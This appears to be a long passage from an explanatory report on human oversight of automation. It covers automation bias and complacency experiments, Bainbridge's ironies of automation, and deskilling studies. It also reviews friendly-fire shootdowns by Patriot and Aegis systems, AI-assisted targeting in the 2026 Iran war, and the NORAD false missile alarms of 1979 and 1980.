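The aid still improved the overall score. The second row of the table comes from subtracting the first from the third.

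| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students handled about 11 more events correctly where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. That is a net gain if all events matter equally, but the students would have been better off without the aid if the 12 events on which it failed had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the others. In a real system, the cases that a machine gets wrong may well be the unusual ones, where mistakes do the most harm.

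Students followed the aid even though they thought, on average, that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Blind faith in computers therefore doesn't fully explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of some responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, though the second person also had arithmetic problems to work on. Telling people that they must verify each instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it, didn't help either. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they overlooked just as many events when the aid was silent.

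Pilots in a simulator made the same error as students pressing buttons for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down on the message alone. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, if there were no other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Wrong AI advice has misled experienced radiologists in much the same way.

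### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such failures follow from how engineers divide up the work. Her paper was mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

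Taking over is harder than ordinary control. Something has usually gone wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions, and the operator should ideally be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation makes operators less skilled. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, but physical skills fade without use. After years of only watching, they may overshoot and make the process swing around the target, as novices do. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

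The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no such preparation and can act only on minimal information.

Operators cannot reliably monitor an automated system. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's research to argue that nobody can keep their attention on a display where little happens for longer than about half an hour. An alarm can be added to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write numbers down without taking them in. If the computer was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and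 can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a system an impossible task.

Bainbridge thought an operator may have time to work out what to do when a failure develops over several minutes, but that the response must be automatic when it develops in a few seconds. If a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She also argued that operators need regular practice, by hand or in a simulator, and that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training because their operators get the least practice on the job.

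Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### How much skill do people lose?

Bainbridge supported her argument with a few studies, and later research supports parts of it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The results for these pilots support Bainbridge's concern about knowledge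 and awareness more than her concern about physical skill.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides a more direct test. It covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. In these unassisted examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

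That is about a fifth fewer, and the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres that never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. Three months is also quick for a skill to decay. The doctors may have kept their ability to recognise a polyp but lost the habit of searching for one, because they had become used to a machine pointing polyps out. The distinction doesn't help a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a habit should be easier to restore than a skill.

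### Does more automation always make recovery worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that automating more of a task improves results while the machine works but makes them worse when it fails. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened people's understanding of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. These harms were greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and chose actions. For example, a pilot who reads "engine 2 is losing pressure" has to think about what to do, but one who reads "shut down engine 2" can follow the instruction without doing so.

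This result seems to conflict with Inagaki's case for "Go" and "Abort" displays because the two concern different situations. Inagaki's pilot has no time for analysis, so a display that supplies the answer helps more often than it hurts. An operator with several minutes can lose more by not thinking.

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic power-plant simulator and reported in 2020 that they had not found it. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they questioned whether results from simple tasks carry over to trained crews in complex plants. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because it lacked a measure of routine performance, assessed the operators' awareness inappropriately and may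 have been too small to detect an effect. They also thought the operators' own ratings showed signs of the trade-off.

A null result from a small study can't overturn 18 experiments, but those experiments provide little evidence about professionals who train for failures every year. The trade-off is therefore a reasonable default assumption for a lightly trained user of a new tool, but it is much less certain for a nuclear crew.

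### Are people and AI better together?

The experiments on complacency and bias used simple aids, often with faults the researchers had built in. By the early 2020s, there were enough studies of people working with AI to estimate how well the two perform together on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

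On average, the combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In a typical experiment, AI helped the person, but leaving the task to the better of the two would have worked better still.

The result of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel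 reviews did little better than chance, so they had no sound basis for overruling it.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations tended to lose when the task was to choose between given options, and did better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. Approving or rejecting an action is the first kind of task.

These figures are for AI systems from 2023 and earlier. AI has improved greatly since then and now outperforms unaided people on many more tasks, so the unfavourable case is more common. But in nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision on every item after seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer who steps in only occasionally has fewer chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

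Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure for a reviewer meant to prevent rare disasters, because stopping one ruinous action can outweigh many needless stops. However, the mammography and luggage experiments give some reason to doubt that a person would notice such a rare action.

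## What happened when crews supervised automatic weapons?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews had to pick out nine enemy ballistic missiles in airspace that coalition aircraft crossed on about 41,000 flights. They engaged all nine, but also shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. In the first shootdown, a crew approved the wrong target. In the second, an officer who apparently meant only to get ready set off an automatic launch.

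### How a Patriot battery fires

Two soldiers control a Patriot battery from radar screens in a truck compartment. Software tracks each object in the sky and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radar missile, which homes in on the battery's radar. The crew are in the loop in semi-automatic mode, where they authorise each launch, and on the loop in automatic mode. They can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

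John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an early US defence against nuclear missiles. Once someone authorised it to start, Safeguard's computer controlled almost the whole battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept warheads at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower, in airspace crowded with aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

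When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for semi-automatic operation. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the automatic mode after the war. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the problems people have supervising such systems. Over the following years, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

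### The Tornado crew approved the launch

On the night of 22 March 2003, the Patriot crew in Kuwait were watching for ballistic missiles. The Tornado began its descent to base from about 18,000 feet and appeared on their radar as an anti-radar missile.

The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, and the American Forces Press Service reported a similar finding by US Central Command. Neither account gives the position of the mode switch, but both describe a human decision to fire.

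Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, writes in *Army of None* that the decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. The crew were therefore in the loop, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes their protocol as largely automatic.

Several safeguards had already failed by the time the crew had to decide. The first was the software's definition of an anti-radar missile, which covered the many types available worldwide when it could have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path met this definition as soon as the plane started to descend.

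The second safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. The battery's equipment for the encrypted version was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Ground staff had tested the jet's equipment before its engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet had replied to any IFF signal during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen had procedures for returning without IFF, but they had no indication that they needed to use them.

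All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although the code would not have helped if the power failure had stopped the Tornado from sending any codes.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The officers who planned the return routes had also failed to account for the Patriot batteries' positions.

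The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, since it would have been flying at their radar.

Sources differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry puts it at about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army of how it had handled human factors, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. In a minute, the crew could have hesitated and perhaps called the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than accept or reject the symbol.

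The battery would presumably have fired at the same target in automatic mode, so the crew did not make the outcome worse. Requiring their approval failed as a safeguard. Its main value was that it let them wait, but their training discouraged waiting.

### An order to get ready launched two missiles

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before anything launched. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned the launchers to ready status.

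On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to an aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The battalion's command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery detected the track and concluded that a missile was heading for its position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators increasingly confident.

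The crews had less reason than they thought to believe the track was a missile. Hawley and Scharre both attribute it to electromagnetic interference and say that no missile existed. The batteries stood in a line along the main road to Baghdad, where their radars may have overlapped. If interference between the radars created the track, the reports were not independent, and a second report added little evidence.

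The officer directing the battle at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Scharre adds that the battery that fired was in manual mode for anti-radar missiles, so the order would not have caused an automatic launch against one.

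Two missiles launched as soon as the launcher was ready. They flew to where the radar had placed the ballistic missile and turned on their own seekers, which found White's jet nearby. By Scharre's account, the jet was sending a correct IFF signal and appeared on the Patriot's radar as an aircraft. White saw the missiles, reported them by radio and tried to evade them, but they hit the jet and killed him.

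While the system was on standby, a person was in the loop and had to act before it could fire. The order to get ready put that person on the loop, able to intervene only while the missiles were in flight. The second look was a sound idea, but it depended on everyone remembering that the order to get ready was also the command to fire.

The accounts differ on some points. In Central Command's version, the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, which the published summary did not explain. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Texas station CBS 11, reports that the battalion's data recorders were also broken. This made an accurate reconstruction almost impossible.

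An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley objected that this was hindsight. The crews had followed their training, and Hawley doubts they knew they had engaged an F/A-18, since their screens showed the target as a ballistic missile. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

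Hawley's objection is convincing as far as the officer's conduct goes. An abort button is useful only to someone who has a reason to press it, and the officer would have needed that reason within seconds. The board's finding still matters for the system's design, because it implies that the evidence existed somewhere but did not reach the right person in time.

### Other crews held fire

Riggs, who was embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, also describes crews who saw false missiles and did not fire. These accounts rely partly on unnamed Army sources, so they are weaker evidence than the official inquiries.

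Shortly after the F/A-18 went down, the radar of another battery about 100 miles to the south displayed White's flight leader's jet as a ballistic missile. This battery had more time because it was further from the front. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data more closely, and the second jet survived.

Patriot operators could call up a display showing whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Both batteries had the same kind of equipment, but only the southern battery's crew had time to use this display. The first battery's missiles launched before anyone checked it.

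The next day, screens at the battery that had killed White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and was authorised to fire by itself, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. The officers were right, though 15 simultaneous missiles would have been suspicious in any case. If one of the tracks had been a real missile, people could have died because the officers distrusted the system.

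A person with outside information had prevented a similar mistake before the invasion. In Kuwait in February, soldiers were watching an apparent missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

By then, a battery in Jordan had also encountered false tracks. The Army later acknowledged in an internal document that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Crews there could not have known how often the system was wrong, which they needed to know to judge how much to trust it.

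### How bad was two in eleven?

US Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets. That is a fratricide rate (the share of engagements against one's own or allied forces) of 18%. *Army of None* gives 25% because it also counts an incident in which an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery's radar. The battery had apparently locked on to the jet, according to *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003), but it did not fire, so 18% is the better measure of how often Patriot's own shots were wrong.

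Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the rate of mistakes precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%.

The share of wrong engagements was so high because real missiles were rare. The crews and their equipment made only two errors in 41,000 flights, or one per 20,500, but there were only nine missiles to engage, so those two shootdowns made up a large part of all engagements. To bring the share down to 1%, they would have had to make no more than one error in about 450,000 flights.

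The same arithmetic applies to IFF. Suppose 1% of friendly aircraft failed to reply to an IFF signal. Over 41,000 flights, about 410 friendly aircraft would not reply, and neither would nine missiles, so only about 2% of the objects that didn't reply would be missiles. Crews also saw speed, height and direction, which should distinguish missiles from aircraft much better. But when the software misread those too, as it did with the Tornado, the lack of a reply was poor evidence of an enemy.

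The 18% figure is also a poor measure of the crews' catch rate, because it leaves out every false track on which they held fire. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, but nobody seems to have counted how many would have led to a launch in automatic mode with the launchers ready. People stopped nearly all the mistakes if most of those tracks would have led to a launch, but contributed much less if few would have.

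### Two explanations for the Patriot shootdowns

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. For the shootdowns, it named three shortcomings:

- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
- The various air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be very much alone.
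- Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, when in fact there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

The Board recommended giving operators more control over what the battery does, along with better IFF and protected return routes for aircraft.

Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army from 2004, puts more weight on how the Army prepared its crews. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but training never covered this. Crews practised fixed drills and passed if they performed them correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

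The first explanation is a reason to add human control, but if the second is right, human control does little good without expertise. Hawley thinks that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that even good crews will struggle to stay alert and keep track of the situation. One general described the job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic, which fits the research on vigilance and complacency.

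A later test, in 2006, supports Hawley's doubts. The Army tested new Patriot software and a larger command post that would take firing decisions away from the two soldiers in the truck. Hawley's team found that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. The unit's training was also inadequate, so the test could not show how the new arrangement would work with skilled operators. In 2017, Hawley wrote that crews still made such mistakes in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

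Hawley had predicted trouble, so he had a stake in showing he was right. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the crews' training or their unquestioning trust in the software. The disagreement is mainly about whether any realistic amount of training would be enough.

### The remedy left the batteries unable to respond in time

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. A battery could now fire only when an Air Force controller approved that specific shot.

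Requiring crews to get approval before firing gave the decision to someone with a wider view of the airspace, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to request and receive approval. Hawley wrote that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

After Patriot batteries had to get permission before firing, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at targets they were defending, so the rule did no visible harm. Iraq had launched nine such missiles before the rule, and the Army credited the first interception over Kuwait with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. If another missile had hit a similar camp while a battery waited for permission, it could have killed many more people than the two mistaken shootdowns did.

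In terms of the break-even condition, the Air Force reduced the chance of a wrongful shot by greatly increasing the harm that delay could cause. That may still have been the right choice in April 2003, if commanders thought Iraq had few missiles left and knew that hundreds of friendly aircraft were flying every day. The choice would be much harder to justify against an enemy with plenty of missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

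### The crew of the Vincennes misread good data

In the Patriot cases, faulty classifications or false tracks misled the crews. The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes reached the wrong conclusion even though the evidence against it was available.

The Vincennes had Aegis, a system that combines a ship's radar, computers and weapons. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, an F-14 fighter and an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off in close succession from a nearby Iranian airport used by both civilians and the military. The crew confused the two radar tracks. The F-14 turned away, while the airliner continued along its normal route towards the ship.

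*Army of None* reports that the airliner was sending an IFF signal and flying a commercial route, but the crew became convinced it was the fighter. Wills, an analyst interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025), says the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 descending to attack. The ship sent several warnings on military and civilian frequencies and received no answer. The captain ordered the crew to fire, and the missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

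The captain had reasons not to wait. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. But the crew also interpreted new information as support for what they already believed. They saw an airliner on its usual route as an attacker heading for the ship, and took its silence as a sign of hostile intent.

Scharre argues that more automation might have prevented the shootdown, since Aegis with well-written rules should not have fired at that aircraft, and a computer would not have become overwhelmed during a gun battle. This is plausible, but it depends on how well the rules are written, and Patriot's rules matched a Tornado when they should not have.

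### How Aegis crews kept control of automatic fire

The Navy responded to the Vincennes incident with expensive training and tighter control over its weapons. Scharre describes a simulator demonstration in which a crew under Captain Galluch fired at imaginary targets in four modes. In manual mode, they launched a missile in under a minute. Partial automation cut that time by more than half. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the computer launched within a few seconds unless someone intervened.

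Throughout the demonstration, an officer held a key that disconnected the weapons from power. The crew turned it to allow each shot, then immediately turned it back. The key worked much like Patriot's standby setting, but everyone in the room knew that turning it in Auto-Special mode would let the computer fire.

Aegis captains also have more influence over the automation than Patriot crews had in 2003. Before a deployment, a ship's officers write and test rules for different threats, such as requiring approval for shots at aircraft but allowing automatic fire at cruise missiles. Only the captain can activate these rules or delegate that authority in writing. Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of his ship. Patriot's operators had a handful of modes, with rules that other people had written years earlier.

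Scharre reported that the Navy had gone nearly 30 years without another accident like that of the Vincennes. This was good evidence for the Navy's methods, though few Aegis ships were under heavy attack for much of that time. The Red Sea campaign of 2024 was a harder test of those methods.

### The Gettysburg fired on its own carrier's jets

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

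The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been launching drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for one of those missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Navy investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, so this was not a case of software firing before anyone could stop it.

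The crew had poor information. Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had to limit its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having radar problems. IFF had failed repeatedly in the weeks before, but the people on duty did not know it was not working that night.

On the Gettysburg, IFF was supposed to be a hard stop, a block that the user cannot override. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post about the incident, explains that the ship's missile system will not fire at a target that gives a valid friendly reply. The block works only if the reply arrives. Under attack, the ship also had to treat as a target anything it could not positively identify as friendly, so an equipment fault made the returning jets look like enemies, as it had the Tornado.

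People missed other chances to correct the mistake. Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that someone had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The captain had been surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned strike aircraft to air defence, and had called superiors to express concern. Not every unit involved had received the air-defence plan.

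A military lawyer was the first person on the carrier group's staff to notice something wrong, after seeing symbols for friendly aircraft where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order the ship to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to TWZ, the ship's crew also ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

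The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so an immediate order might have prevented the second. The delay mattered less because the second missile missed and the ship did not fire at the third jet. But this was a simple decision for a reviewer, because the people under fire had given a clear warning and holding fire was safe, at least for a few seconds. A long pause during an attack would also have been dangerous.

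U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, too little cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain strongly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group whose air defence it was directing.

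Investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available, and neither responsible nor prudent. They also acknowledged that some causes were beyond the captain's control. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. The IFF fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

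The Gettysburg case shows that the Navy's methods had not solved the problem. The ship had a more experienced commander than the Patriot battery did, a person making the final decision, and a system designed to block shots at friendly aircraft. These protections failed together because they relied on the same degraded information, and the people who might have recognized the mistake had spent little time working with the crew.

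### Where the errors came from

The four shootdowns had different combinations of causes. The table separates errors in what the equipment detected from errors in how software or people used that information.

| Shootdown | Sensors and identification | Software | Crew | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The jet's IFF gave no reply, and the battery lacked a second set of codes | Criteria for anti-radar missiles were too broad | Accepted the classification and fired without waiting | Taught crews to fire early, deployed a battery without data links and planned routes without regard to it |
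| F/A-18, 2003 | Radar interference probably created a false track | Classified the track as a ballistic missile and launched once the launchers were ready | Relied on matching reports and overlooked the automatic mode | Relied on a confusing standby procedure and did not share warnings of false tracks |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The airliner's IFF signal and route were available | No clear error | Confused the airliner with a fighter | The captain ordered the shot during a gun battle |
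| Super Hornet, 2024 | IFF, Link 16 and radar coverage were degraded | Aegis faults affected IFF on several ships | Tagged the jets as unknown and gave the captain little backup | The captain ordered the shots, the staff gave no prompt cease-fire order, and the group had trained together too little |

The table divides the blame only roughly, because some errors fit more than one column. Missing IFF codes, for example, are an equipment problem that planning helped cause. The table still shows why one remedy would not have worked in all four cases. Slower approval would probably have saved the Tornado, and a reliable automatic check might have saved the airliner. In the F/A-18 case, the officers needed a control that made the consequences of their order obvious.

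### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

Air-defence crews have to decide before an incoming object reaches them. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, AI raised the pace of attacks on ground targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less.

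We can't tell from this average how long anyone examined each target, because many people can work in parallel and planners can select targets in advance. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working for 24 hours. The quality of review depends on how many people did it and what evidence they had.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so it is not yet publicly known how much of the error came from old data, software or the people who approved the strike.

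Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. A human also made the final decision to fire at the Tornado. If the intelligence about the school was out of date, a reviewer would have needed a newer source, such as a recent image of the site, to find the mistake.

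## When has a person stopped a disaster that a machine's error invited?

In 1979 and 1980, American computers falsely warned of Soviet missile attacks. Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the officers on duty could check the warnings against a second source, and they recognised the errors within minutes. A Soviet officer in 1983 and an airline crew in 2008 also handled a machine's error well, though it is less clear how much harm they prevented.

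### Two ways to detect a missile

The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars to track the missile a few minutes later. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that each method is a check on the other because the two depend on different physical effects.

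The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian centre in Colorado, combined the data and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, its backup, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all three. Duty officers at those posts could therefore compare NORAD's missile count with the sensor data.

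They had to do it quickly because an intercontinental missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and a submarine's missile could arrive sooner and destroy the command posts.

When data looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a second kind of call, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders. A third kind would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. From January 1979 to June 1980, the duty officers held 3,850 calls of the first kind, about seven a day, and 147 of them concerned a possible threat to North America.

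### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. NORAD was testing software on the computers that handled real warnings, and a simulated attack got into the live display. The computers automatically sent the false warning to other command posts. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

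*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, describes how officers at SAC and the Pentagon recognized a false warning of attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, the officers had noticed things that did not fit a real attack. The radars were working normally but detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, the officers concluded that the attack was false.

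By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. No nuclear bombers moved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that political tension was low, which made people sceptical from the beginning.

After the officers caught the error, NORAD got a separate $16 million test site to prevent another one, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but had not received the funds.

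### Three minutes to recognise an error, half an hour to stand down

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next false alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to show that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. But SAC's instructions were to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, so within two minutes bomber crews were going to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards another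 220 that had supposedly already landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts had different numbers. Defense Secretary Brown wrote in a memo to Carter, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), that the officers needed two to three minutes to reach this conclusion.

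Ending the response took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, apparently to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. This set off other procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

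Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, even though everyone knew about the first alarm and the sensors again showed nothing. About three minutes after the warning appeared, NORAD formally declared that it had no confidence in it, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980). SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

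Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's response because bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack, and a crew can switch its engines off again. SAC nevertheless changed its instructions so that duty officers would normally compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD stopped using the attack format for its test messages. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages, because its own screens had stayed clear and its staff could not see the false numbers it was sending.

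### How close were the American alarms to disaster?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, since only people could order a launch and those people had judged the data correctly. GAO auditors told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both conclusions can be right, because a premature reaction could fall far short of a launch.

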